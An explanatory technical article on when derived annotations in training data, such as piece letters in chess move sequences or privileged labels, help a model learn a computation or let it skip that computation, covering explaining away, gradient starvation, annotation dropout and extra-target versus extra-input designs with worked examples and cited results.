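# When Derived Annotations in Training Data Help a Model Learn a Computation, and When They Replace It

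## What a derived annotation is and how to tell whether a model has learned the computation

Machine-learning models learn from examples, to which people or programs often add notes, such as the type of piece beside a chess move, a radiologist's mark on a scan, or a star rating above a review. Many of these notes are derived annotations, meaning that a careful reader could work them out from the rest of the example. A derived annotation can help a model learn to work out the same thing, or the model can rely on the annotation instead and fail when it is removed.

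Chess is a useful example because its rules determine what is correct. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained small language models on games written as bare moves. Each move gives the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, so a game might open e2e4 e7e5 g1f3. In other versions of the data, some or all moves are preceded by the letter of the moving piece, such as P for pawn or N for knight. With every move labeled, the same game opens P e2e4 P e7e5 N g1f3. The letters add no information about the game, because anyone who knows the starting position can replay the moves and see that a knight left g1.

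Suppose the game continues b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, and White then moves a piece from f1. The input is the moves so far together with f1, and the model has to predict the target, which is the landing square (b5 in this game). A legal answer depends on facts the text doesn't state: a bishop stands on f1, a pawn still blocks g2, and e2 is empty. The hidden state is the information that determines the right answer but isn't written in the input. Here it is the position on the board. The underlying computation is the procedure that derives the hidden state from the raw input and then the answer from the hidden state. In this example, it replays the moves, finds what stands on f1, and works out where that piece can go. The piece letter is a derived annotation because replaying the moves yields it.

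### Terms from training

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the targets. The gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, which determines the direction training moves them. When the model already gives the right answer a probability near one, the loss and gradient are both near zero, so the weights hardly change. An annotation that lets the model predict the answer without doing the underlying computation can therefore leave that computation untrained.

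Language models learn by next-token prediction, which means predicting each token in a text from the tokens before it. In the chess data, each square is one token. Training usually uses teacher forcing, in which the earlier tokens always come from the data. The model therefore always predicts from correct annotations during training, but in use it may have to predict from annotations it generated itself.

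Privileged information is available in training but not when the model is used. The piece letters are privileged if the finished model will read only bare moves. An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from different conditions than the training data. For a model trained on human games, a game of random legal moves is out-of-distribution. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) to test whether they encode some quantity.

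### Labels the input determines and labels that add something

The input determines the piece letter beside a move, but a scan may not determine the biopsy result beside it, in which case the biopsy label adds outside information. Write x for the input, y for the target and a for the annotation. If a is a function of x, then H(y | x, a) = H(y | x), where H is Shannon entropy, the uncertainty that remains about y. The annotation therefore adds no information about y beyond what x contains, and a model that loses it could in principle recover that information from x. Outside information cannot be recovered this way, however well the model was trained, so a drop in accuracy after losing it is weak evidence about what the model learned.

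The equation assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measures information by what a limited class of predictors can extract, and by that measure computation can create information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models on chess games written as the moves followed by the final board, and on the same games with the board first. Both orders contain the same total Shannon information, but with enough computing power for training, the board-first order was harder to predict and, by the paper's estimate, gave the models more structure to learn. With little computing power, the difference disappeared. So a label that adds no Shannon information can still save a limited model computation, and its position affects what there is to learn.

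Where a label is placed also matters because a next-token predictor reads from left to right, and a label derived from the whole example may come before the part it is derived from. After h7h6 in the game above, White has thirteen pieces that can legally move. Adding B, for bishop, before the next move leaves only two possible starting squares, c1 and f1. The letter depends on the next move, which the model has not yet read, so it gives the model new information about White's choice. Between f1 and b5, the same letter would add no information, because the earlier moves and f1 already determine it. The early letter gives away part of the answer, but the model still has to track where the bishops are to use it.

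### Where an annotation can sit

There are two basic uses of an annotation, extra input and extra target, and two further arrangements built from them.

- As an extra input, the annotation sits beside x and the model reads both. The loss is −log p(y | x, a). Nothing in it rewards the model for being able to produce a.
- As an extra target, the annotation is something the model must predict from x alone. The loss is −log p(y | x) − λ log q(a | x), where q is the model's prediction of the annotation and λ sets how much it counts. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, did this by adding an output to a chess model that classifies each of the 64 squares as empty or as holding one of twelve pieces. The benchmark *Chess-World-Model* (2026) likewise uses the board as a supervised target.
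- Only a teacher may see it. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's outputs. If the teacher reads x and a while the student reads x, the annotation reaches the student only through its effect on the teacher's probabilities.
- As a token in the sequence, the annotation is first a target and then an input. The loss is −log p(a | x) − log p(y | x, a): the model predicts the annotation, then reads the true one and goes on. Dropping the first term turns it into an extra input.

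The piece letters in the chess study are tokens in the sequence. In one version, they appear before a random 15 percent of moves in training and before no moves at test time. Annotation dropout means leaving the annotation out of some training examples, as this version does.

### Removing the annotation

A model has learned the underlying computation if, without the annotation, it can work out the hidden state from the raw input and use it to reach the answer, even on inputs unlike those in its training data. The simplest check is to remove the annotation and measure accuracy.

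If a model has seen a letter before every move in training and then fails on games without letters, the cause may be the unfamiliar format rather than an inability to track the pieces. When Toshniwal and colleagues put letters on every training move and on none in validation, the model's error was too high to include in their chart, but that result alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show the problem in medical imaging. Their classifier correctly found a brain tumour in a scan, then switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image and left the tumour visible.

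One remedy is to train the model on inputs with parts missing. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports retraining two image models with half of each image's patches removed at random. The retraining mattered for a convolutional network, an older design for image recognition, but not for a vision transformer, which can skip the missing patches. Retraining takes computing time, and the test results then apply to the retrained model, not the original.

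The size of the drop also depends on how much information the removal destroys. Earlier work had found that convolutional networks lose more accuracy when researchers suppress shape than when they suppress texture, which suggested that the networks rely on shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two manipulations at points where they reduced the differences between categories by similar amounts. All five convolutional networks then lost more accuracy from blurring texture than from distorting shape. This problem mostly doesn't arise when the remaining input fully determines the removed label, but removing a piece letter written before the move also removes information about the player's choice.

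Passing a removal test can also be misleading. Balogh and Jelasity's models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75 percent of the time on test games. The researchers then had an opponent choose legal moves to provoke illegal replies. After random openings of 60 moves, a model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in 86 percent of games. Its near-perfect score had depended on familiar positions, so a removal test that uses only familiar inputs is weak.

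### Making the annotation false

Another check is to give the model a wrong annotation. In the chess example, this could mean writing N before a move from f1 when the piece there is a bishop. A knight on f1 could reach d2, e3 or g3, while the bishop can reach e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. No square is on both lists, so the predicted square shows whether the model relied on the letter or the move history.

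Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, ran a test of this kind by giving four language models multiple-choice questions and asking for answers without extended reasoning. They added a sentence saying that a subject expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The models switched to that option on 41.1 percent of the questions they had answered correctly without the sentence. When the sentence said instead that most people who saw the question had chosen that option, the models switched on 12.5 percent.

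Such a switch does not prove that the model cannot do the computation, because relying on a label is sensible if it has nearly always been right. Ravikiran and Vohra also varied the reliability that the prompt claimed for the source. As the claimed reliability rose from 20 to 90 percent, Google's Gemma model went from switching in 1.3 percent of cases to 58.6 percent, which looks like weighing evidence. Alibaba's Qwen model switched in roughly a quarter of cases regardless of the claim. Jiang and colleagues note more generally that a conflict between cues shows which one the model follows when they disagree, not how much its ordinary performance depends on each.

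The false cue also must not include other cues. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) criticises a well-known set of test images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, because the texture part also kept colour and pieces of outline. A paragraph of expert commentary may have the same problem, though a chess letter does not.

Running the test without annotations as well can show whether a gap between true and false annotations comes from the true ones helping or the false ones hurting. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) gave models questions about images along with a hint that either restated the roles in the question or swapped them. One Qwen model scored 4.95 percentage points higher with true hints than with swapped ones, but the gap came from the harm done by the swapped hints. Compared with no hint, true hints changed its accuracy by −0.72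 points and swapped hints by −5.66.

### Probing the activations

Removal and falsification test only a model's answers, while a probe examines its internal activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines the method as training a separate classifier to predict a property from a trained model's activations at some layer. In chess, that property could be the piece on each square. Toshniwal and colleagues tested for similar information without a classifier. They gave a model the moves so far, followed by N for knight, and checked whether it named a square with a knight on it. This works only if the model's training data included piece letters.

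A high score may reflect the probe's own learning. Belinkov describes a control in which the probe is retrained on random labels. If it still does well, it is memorising. A high score may also reflect information that is obvious from the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) therefore places each score between a floor, the score that simple features of the input achieve, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the full input. The share of this gap that the probe recovers is (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

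Garg applied this to Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on the moves of Othello, a game in which discs change colour when the opponent traps them. A baseline that records who placed each disc and ignores later colour changes is 80 percent accurate. A linear probe for black, white or empty reached 74 percent, and (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30, so that score is no evidence that the model tracks the changes. But a linear probe for "mine", "theirs" or empty reached 99 percent and recovered 92 percent of the gap, because the model encoded the board relative to the player whose turn it was. A low score can therefore mean the researcher probed for the wrong form of the quantity.

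Even a sound score shows only that the information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers edit the activations and check how the output changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Othello-GPT's creators changed the board encoded inside it, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports a similar intervention with the same kind of effect.

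The chess models look different. Balogh and Jelasity tested the model trained on human games with the board as an extra target against an opponent that chose moves meant to confuse its board probe. When the model answered with an illegal move, that move was also illegal on the board decoded from its activations in about 98 percent of cases. In those cases, the activations contained the information needed to avoid the error, but the prediction did not reflect it. The probe read only the last layer, which is followed by little except the output step, so earlier layers may still make some use of a board. Editing those layers would test this.

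## Why training stops once the annotation explains the answer

Whether a model learns the underlying computation depends largely on how much error remains once the model has read the annotation. For an input X, annotation A and answer Y, the conditional mutual information I(Y; X | A) measures how much information X adds about Y once A is known. It equals H(Y | A) − H(Y | X, A). If A determines Y, both terms are zero, so I(Y; X | A) = 0. The lowest average loss any model can reach is H(Y | X, A), so a model that reads only A can reach zero loss. Training then stops, whatever the model does with X. This is explaining away, because the annotation accounts for the answer and leaves little error to train the underlying computation. Rich Caruana and Virginia de Sa gave an early description of this mechanism.

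Most annotations fix only part of the answer. In the chess example, a B between f1 and b5 settles which kind of piece is moving but not which squares are blocked. Errors in the landing square still train the model to track the blocking pieces, but they no longer train it to work out what stands on f1. (If the model also has to predict the letter, that prediction can still train it.)

The information argument shows only that a model can reach the lowest loss without using X. When A is a function of X, a model can also reach that loss by computing everything from X and ignoring A. Which solution a model learns depends on the path training takes.

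### A worked case

Let the hidden state s have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target be s itself. The input is x = s and the annotation is a = 3s. The model predicts ua + vx, which equals (3u + v)s, so half the mean squared error is

L = ½(1 − 3u − v)².

Every pair of weights with 3u + v = 1 gives zero loss, including u = 0, v = 1, which uses only the input, and u = 1/3, v = 0, which uses only the annotation.

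Gradient descent changes u at the rate 3(1 − 3u − v) and v at the rate 1 − 3u − v. The annotation is three times as large as the input, so u grows three times as fast as v. If both weights start at zero, u equals 3v throughout, and training stops when 10v = 1, which gives u = 0.3 and v = 0.1. With the annotation, the output is 0.9s + 0.1s = s, which is correct. Removing the annotation leaves an output of 0.1s, a tenth of what it should be, and the training loss doesn't show this error.

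More generally, if a = ks, then v ends at 1/(1 + k²). An annotation that duplicates the input (k = 1) would take half the weight. Real networks can split the weight less evenly. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) reports that networks given two identical copies of an input tended to rely on one copy and ignore the other.

The result also depends on the model's weights when the annotation first appears. If the model already has v = 1 and u = 0, the loss is zero and training doesn't change the weights. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a related effect in neural networks. An easy feature dominated the activations when the networks learned it alongside a hard one. The gap between the two features disappeared when the networks learned the hard feature first and the analysis counted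 all the input patterns that make it up. Learning the computation first doesn't fully protect it, though, because weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would slowly move the linear model along the line 3u + v = 1 towards its smallest pair of weights, which is again close to u = 0.3, v = 0.1.

### Leaving the annotation out of some examples

Annotation dropout removes the tie between these solutions. If training blanks the annotation in a share p of examples, by setting a to zero, the loss becomes

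L = ½(1 − p)(1 − 3u − v)² + ½p(1 − v)².

The second term is zero only at v = 1, and the first term is then zero only at u = 0. So the only minimum is the solution that works with or without the annotation.

*Knockout* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general version. Random blanking trains one model on a weighted sum of two losses, one for predicting y from x and a, and one for predicting y from x alone. A sufficiently flexible model that minimises the sum gets both predictions right. The placeholder for a blank must be a value that the annotation never, or almost never, takes, so that the model can recognise it. Blanking must also be independent of x and y. If clinicians skipped the easy scans, a hospital's missing marks would break this second condition, because a blank would be a clue to the answer. For such cases, *Knockout* uses one placeholder for marks that were already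 missing and another for marks that training removes.

These guarantees describe the minimum of the loss, not how long training takes to reach it. In the linear case, the error in each direction shrinks in proportion to e^(−ct), where c is the curvature of the loss in that direction and t is the number of steps times the step size. A model trained on x alone has c = 1. With 10 percent of annotations blanked, the two curvatures are about 9.01 and 0.09, so learning in the lower-curvature direction takes about eleven times as long as training on x alone.

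The weight u adjusts quickly to whatever error v leaves. Training first brings the weights close to u = 0.3, v = 0.1, where the annotated examples produce almost no error. After that, v changes mainly because of the tenth of the examples whose annotations are blanked. The error without annotations falls to 1 percent at about t = 50, compared with t = 4.6 for a model trained without annotations.

| Share of annotations blanked | Slowest curvature | Slowdown compared with x alone |
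|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.009 | 111 times |
| 10% | 0.090 | 11 times |
| 50% | 0.445 | 2.2 times |
| 85% | 0.692 | 1.4 times |

The last row corresponds to the chess data in which 15 percent of moves carry a letter, although a chess model is highly nonlinear. Some developers who put a source address before training documents also leave it out for part of training.

Removing the annotation later in training may not undo its effect in a deep nonlinear network. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) examines networks that combine several sources of information. In deep linear networks, disabling one source can completely stop the network from learning other useful features early in training. The linear networks eventually discard this poor solution, but the nonlinear networks did not.

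### Why harder computations suffer more

In the worked case, the input only needs a weight of 1. Suppose instead that it passes through two layers, so that v = w₁w₂, and both weights start at 0.1. The gradient on each weight is multiplied by the other, which is small at first, while the annotation still has a direct route to the output. The annotation therefore removes the error before v has grown much, and training ends with u ≈ 0.33 and v ≈ 0.0125. Without the annotation, the trained model's output is about 1/80 of what it should be, compared with 1/100 before training.

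*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) analyses harder computations using parity, the product of several inputs that are each +1 or −1. The answer is the parity of one set of inputs, and the parity of a smaller set is a shortcut that usually gives the same answer. At the start of training, the gradient towards a parity shrinks by a factor of roughly √n for each extra input in the product, where n is the total number of inputs, so with 100 inputs the factor is about ten. The network therefore learns the shortcut first.

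The shortcut then weakens the remaining signal further. Let r be the share of training examples in which the shortcut is right. A model that relies only on the shortcut does best by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of r. Its remaining error is 1 − r when the shortcut is right and r when it is wrong. The average is 2r(1 − r), compared with ½ for a model that has learned nothing, so the gradient towards the true computation shrinks to 4r(1 − r) times its original size. This factor is 0.36 for a shortcut that is right 90 percent of the time, 0.04 at 99 percent, and zero at 100 percent, which is consistent with the information argument.

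A reliable but imperfect shortcut should delay a model's learning of the computation without preventing it. In experiments with unlimited new examples, Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the true parity perfectly, even when the shortcut was right 99 percent of the time. With limited data, slower learning led to worse final performance. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the true computation slowed learning substantially.

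A network that has not learned the harder feature may contain no usable information about it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on an easy feature and a hard one. When the easy feature was the better predictor, even a nonlinear probe could not recover the hard feature from the activations.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues defined it formally in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Each feature i has a strength sᵢ in the training data, and the trained network has a response zᵢ to it. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j (dzⱼ/d(sᵢ²) < 0). The worked case has the same form, since v = 1/(1 + k²) falls as k²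 rises.

The paper's theorem shows that learning the stronger of two features suppresses learning of the weaker one. It assumes two classes, two features that overlap slightly in the training examples, a network wide enough for its output to be nearly linear in its weights, and cross-entropy loss, the −log p loss that language models use. Under this loss, once one feature makes the right answer nearly certain, that example provides little gradient for learning the others. A nearly linear network trained with squared error would instead learn unrelated features independently.

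Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a thought experiment in which a network learns from a chess book with red arrows marking the best moves. The network can reach zero training loss by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows, and it will typically learn to follow the arrows because that is simpler. In their view, the harm is that the network fails to learn chess, not that it learns to follow the arrows. The book still contains everything needed to learn chess, but once the network follows the arrows, no error remains to train it further.

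They also tested a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on large outputs and so discourages extreme confidence based on one feature. The task was to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). Colour agreed with the label in 80 to 90 percent of training images but only 10 percent of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7 percent with ordinary training and 68.4 percent with spectral decoupling, close to the 73.0 percent of a network trained on grey images. The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned colour, but its colour-based predictions were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh them. The researchers used the test conditions to tune every method, so these scores show what the penalty can do under favourable conditions.

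Gradient starvation is probably only part of the reason networks prefer shortcuts. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show gradients diminishing during training. It also cites evidence that methods that do not use gradients favour simple solutions too, perhaps because such solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights. If so, networks would still somewhat prefer an easy annotation even if every feature received a full gradient. Batch size may also matter. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) derives a result in which computing each update from the whole dataset favours shortcuts and computing it from small random batches favours the correct features.

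A more reliable shortcut can help. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to say whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer is odd or even. They counted a run as successful if the model at some point answered every example correctly on a test where the shortcut was always wrong. For transformers with two layers and two attention heads, no runs succeeded when the shortcut was right in half of the training examples, which made it uninformative, but 77 percent succeeded when it was right in 90 percent. For models with one layer and one head, the success rate fell from 33 percent to zero.

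Chou and Hoang suggest that once the model has learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it produce almost no gradient, so most of the gradient comes from the exceptions. At 90 percent, the exceptions produced about 17 times as much gradient as the other examples in the larger models. The ratio was about nine in the smallest models, which never learned the rule, so a large gradient from the exceptions was not enough to teach it. The evidence is correlational, and with stronger weight decay, 15 of 21 successful runs later fell back towards the shortcut.

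Chou and Hoang's result seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' finding that reliable shortcuts slow learning. One difference is that Chou and Hoang reused a fixed set of 16,384 examples, which may have let models memorise answers when the shortcut was uninformative. In both studies the shortcut was sometimes wrong, whereas an annotation that is always right produces no exceptions. Annotation dropout is one way to create examples the annotation cannot explain.

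### When the annotation explains away mistakes

In the cases so far, explaining away has suppressed something useful, but it can also suppress the memorising of wrong labels. *Transfer and Marginalize* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) considers an annotator who labels images at random. A network given only the images can fit these labels only by memorising them, which damages the features it learns. If the network is also given the identity of whoever provided each label, it can attribute the random labels to that annotator.

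The TRAM method uses a network with two output heads. A shared part turns the image x into features. The privileged head receives those features and the privileged information a, while the plain head receives only the features. Both heads learn to predict the training label, but only errors from the privileged head update the shared part. After training, only the plain head makes predictions.

In a small test, Collier and colleagues trained networks to fit a sine curve after replacing about 30 percent of the targets with random values. One network's input included a flag marking the replaced targets. They then froze each network's features and fitted a linear model to them without the flag. The features learned with the flag gave a nearly perfect fit to the true average, and those learned without it did substantially worse.

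Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, varied the privileged information to find out what makes it useful. One of their datasets was CIFAR-10N, which contains small images in ten classes that people had relabelled. They used its "worst" version, which takes a wrong label whenever any annotator gave one, so only 59.8 percent of labels are correct. They compared TRAM with approximate marginalization, which trains a single network on x and a, then at test time averages the network's predictions over typically about 1,000 values of a.

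An ordinary network without privileged information reached 80.6 percent accuracy on correctly labelled test images, compared with 93.5 percent for a network trained on correct labels.

| Privileged information | TRAM | Approximate marginalization |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own annotator data | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| A flag showing whether the label is wrong | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| The training label itself | 48.9% | 22.6% |
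| The flag, plus the label only where it is wrong | 89.3% | 92.0% |

When the annotation a is the training label, the privileged head can copy it. On a related dataset, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that this head quickly fitted every training label, right or wrong, which left the shared features without a useful gradient. Marginalization does even worse because a network that copies a gives nearly the same average prediction for every image. Marginalization's accuracy fell to 10.0 percent, which is chance, without early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out data peaks.

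In the table's last row, the network can copy only the wrong labels. Those examples then produce little error, so the shared features learn mostly from the correctly labelled images. Providing this annotation requires knowing which labels are wrong, so it is a diagnostic tool and not a practical method. On a version of the much larger ImageNet dataset with fewer wrong labels, TRAM scored 66.8 percent with it, below the 68.3 percent of an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10N, the dataset's own annotator data consisted of averages over batches of images and barely helped. On another dataset, which had details for each individual label, TRAM scored 64.9 percent using the annotator data, against 55.0 percent for an ordinary network.

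The researchers also tried distillation, giving the privileged information only to the teacher. When that information was the training label, the student reached 80.7 percent on CIFAR-10N, about the same as an ordinary network. A teacher that copies the labels just passes them on, so the student still has to learn from the images. But on ImageNet with many wrong labels, a student trained the same way scored 39.0 percent, compared with 50.2 percent when the teacher had no privileged information.

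Enlarging the part of the network that processes privileged information also made the network more likely to use that information as a shortcut. The shortcut became less likely with a larger image-processing part, because the network then had enough capacity to memorise wrong labels from the images themselves.

A correct derived annotation differs because there is no mistake for it to explain. Collier and colleagues proved that in a linear model, privileged information reduces error if it varies enough for a given x, or if enough of its average value lies outside what a linear function of x can express. The annotation a = 3s meets neither condition. A chess position is a nonlinear function of the moves, so it could meet the second. But the proof assumes that the annotation's average value for each x is known at test time. For a derived annotation, that value is the annotation itself, so the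 proof assumes that the computation the model was supposed to learn has already been done.

*Pi-DUAL* (Wang, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, 2023) separates the two routes more strictly. One network predicts from the image and another from the privileged information, and a gate that reads only the privileged information sets how much each contributes. On ImageNet with many wrong labels, this beat the best earlier accuracy by 6.8 percentage points. But if the privileged information reveals the correct labels as well as the wrong ones, the gate can send every example to the network that reads it, and the image network gets no training.

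Language model developers deliberately use explaining away in inoculation prompting, where they fine-tune a model on examples of an unwanted trait under a prompt that asks for that trait. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposes that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to adopt it generally. Only prompts whose meaning fitted the trait worked. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that prompts work better when they elicit the trait more strongly before training, which is consistent with their working by reducing the remaining error. Inoculation can also affect traits it doesn't target. In one experiment, inoculating models against writing in Spanish also changed how much they learned to write in capital letters, which *Inoculation Prompting* does not explain.

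## The same annotation as an extra input or an extra target

An annotation can explain away the answer only if the model receives it. If the model has to predict the annotation instead, training adds an error that the model can reduce only by using the input. In the earlier linear example, when 3s is a target, the model can produce the answer only through v, so training has to bring v to 1.

Caruana and de Sa (1996), in *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors*, compared using the same feature as an extra input and as an extra target. They drew two numbers, A and B, between −5 and 5 and gave a small neural network a ten-digit binary code for each. The network had to predict sigmoid(A + B), where the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The main difficulty is decoding A and B from their binary digits. The extra feature was sigmoid(A − B), which is a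 derived annotation because the same two codes determine it, apart from rounding.

Each network trained on only 50 examples, and the table gives the average error over 50 repetitions with new data.

| Use of sigmoid(A − B) | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Not used | 0.0648 |
| Extra input | 0.0647 |
| Extra target | 0.0631 |

The extra target had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.013), but the extra input did not. For random A and B, A + B and A − B are uncorrelated, so putting weight on the extra input does little to reduce the error. The input could help in principle, because A + B = 2A − (A − B), so a network that reads A − B needs to decode only A. But there is no sign in the results that the network learned to do this.

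When the same feature, sigmoid(A − B), is a target rather than an input, the network must decode both A and B to predict it. The two outputs share a hidden layer, so errors in predicting sigmoid(A − B) also train the decoding that sigmoid(A + B) needs. The improvement is small, at 2.6 percent.

### Clean inputs and noisy targets

In another experiment, Caruana and de Sa used A and B themselves as the extra features, with random noise added. When the noise was low, the features helped more as inputs than as targets, because the network could skip the decoding. As the noise grew, the inputs helped less and then did harm, though with very large noise the error moved back towards that of a network without the extra features. Once the noise passed a certain level, the features helped more as targets, and they never did the harm that noisy inputs did.

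Noisy inputs do harm for two reasons. In a small training set, they correlate with the answer partly by chance, so the network relies on them and passes their noise on to its output. They also reduce the error that would otherwise train the decoding. Noise in a target is less damaging because the network tends to learn a smooth function that averages over it. Another test involved assigning a number to one of two overlapping groups. The extra feature was more useful as an input than as a target when its correlation with the number was above about 0.75, and less useful below that.

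These networks still had the extra inputs at test time, so the advantage of clean inputs applies only to annotations that will also be available when the model is used. This excludes privileged information, which is available only during training. In earlier work on predicting pneumonia risk, Caruana and colleagues had laboratory results for past patients but would not have them for new ones. Predicting the results as extra targets worked better than estimating them and using the estimates as inputs.

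In *Using Feature Selection to Find Inputs that Work Better as Extra Outputs*, Caruana and de Sa found a similar effect in DNA data. The task was to classify the middle of a 60-letter stretch of DNA as one of two kinds of boundary between coding and non-coding sections, or as neither. A network given the 30 most useful features as inputs was 94.16 percent accurate. Adding the next 30 as inputs lowered accuracy to 93.66 percent, while adding them as targets raised it to 94.32 percent.

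That gain is slight, although the loss fell more clearly, from 0.180 to 0.167. The network with extra targets also had 800 hidden units, while the others had 320. Caruana and de Sa argue that this didn't favour the extra targets, because 320 was close to the best size for the other networks and the larger network had not been tuned. The extra features are not strictly derived annotations, because they describe other letters in the same stretch, which the 30 inputs don't fully determine.

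### When conditions change

Xie, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *In-N-Out*, analysed what happens when a model meets conditions unlike those in its training data. Let x be the input, such as a satellite image, y the answer, such as the type of land, and z the annotation, such as climate data. Their model has three equations:

- w = Bx
- z = Mw + Nu
- y = p·w + q·u + noise

Here w is a short list of features that x determines, u stands for influences that can't be inferred from x, and B, M, N, p and q are fixed weights. Both z and y depend on w and u.

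A model that reads both x and z can compute w from x and then use z to work out u. Given enough training examples, it therefore has a lower error under the original conditions than a model that reads only x, which cannot account for the effect of u on y. This advantage comes entirely from outside information, since N would be zero for a derived annotation.

A small example shows how the extra input can also do harm. Suppose the input is x = w, the target is y = w + u₁ + noise, and the annotation consists of two numbers, w + u₁ and u₂. The input, u₁, u₂ and the noise each have variance 1. A linear regression trained on 100 examples without the annotation has a mean squared error of about 2, half from u₁ and half from the noise. Adding the annotation as an input reduces the error to about 1.03.

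The second number, u₂, has no effect on y, but the regression will give it a small weight by chance, typically about 0.1. If the variance of u₂ rises to 1,000 under new conditions, that weight adds about 0.1² × 1,000 = 10 to the error. The regression that ignores the annotation still has an error of about 2. More training examples would shrink the weight, but a large enough rise in the variance of u₂ would cancel the improvement.

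To use z as a target, Xie and colleagues first train a model to predict z from x through a narrow layer with as many units as w has features. Since u is independent of x, the best prediction of z is MBx, so the narrow layer has to learn w or an equivalent set of features. The model then learns y from those features. In linear regression, the error from limited data grows with the number of inputs, so reducing 100 inputs to 5 features cuts that part of the error by a factor of 20 under the original conditions.

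Their theorem covers changed conditions too. For any change in the distributions of x and u that the model allows, the expected error after this pretraining is no higher than the error from ignoring z. The theorem assumes that:

- every relationship is linear and stays the same when conditions change;
- x affects y only through w, and z depends on every part of w;
- the model can pretrain on unlimited pairs of x and z, without answers, from both the old and the new conditions.

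The guarantee compares pretraining a model to predict z with ignoring z. It doesn't cover using z as an input. The guarantee should also hold for derived annotations, because pretraining uses only the part of z that can be predicted from x.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on three datasets. In CelebA, the model predicted the gender label of a celebrity's photograph, and the annotation listed seven attributes, such as makeup or a beard. The new conditions were photographs of people wearing hats. In the cropland data, the model predicted whether a satellite image showed mostly cropland, and the annotation gave the location and measurements at light frequencies missing from the input. The model trained on three Midwestern US states, and the new conditions were Indiana and Kentucky. In the land-cover data, the model classified satellite readings into six land types, and the annotation was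 climate data. The model trained on places outside Africa, and the new conditions were places in Africa.

Each cell in the table gives accuracy under the original conditions, then under the new ones.

| Use of the annotation | CelebA | Cropland | Land cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 90.5% / 72.6% | 94.5% / 90.3% | 75.9% / 58.3% |
| Extra input | 92.4% / 77.4% | 95.3% / 84.2% | 76.6% / 54.8% |
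| Extra target | 94.0% / 77.7% | 95.1% / 91.6% | 72.5% / 61.0% |
| Both (In-N-Out) | 93.4% / 79.4% | 95.5% / 91.9% | 77.4% / 61.5% |

The method in the last row combines the two uses. A model that takes the annotation as input generates labels for extra examples from the original conditions, and a model pretrained to predict the annotation is then trained on those labels.

Extra targets raised accuracy under new conditions on all three datasets, while extra inputs lowered it on both satellite tasks. On CelebA, extra inputs helped almost as much as extra targets. Xie and colleagues suggest that the CelebA attributes are robust, meaning they relate to the answer in much the same way whether or not the person is wearing a hat. Of the three datasets' annotations, these attributes are also the closest to derived annotations, since a person can read them off the photograph.

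The cropland result depended on one part of the annotation, the location. Without it, the extra input gave accuracy 1.5 points above the baseline in the new states. Location helps a model fill in gaps between places it has seen, but gives it little basis for predictions elsewhere.

The benefit of the extra target also depended on where the pretraining data came from. In a smaller land-cover test, pretraining only on places outside Africa gave 57.7 percent accuracy in Africa, no better than ignoring the climate data. Pretraining on places both inside and outside Africa gave 59.8 percent. As in the work by Caruana and de Sa, the models with extra inputs still received the true annotation during testing, so these results don't measure how much accuracy they would lose without it.

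### Predicting explanations

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) used written explanations as targets for a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards for its actions. The agent was rewarded for choosing the odd one out of four objects in a simulated room. For example, one object might have a unique colour, while the shapes, textures and positions came in pairs. During training, the agent also had to predict sentences that described a nearby object or explained why its choice was right or wrong. It did not need the sentences afterwards.

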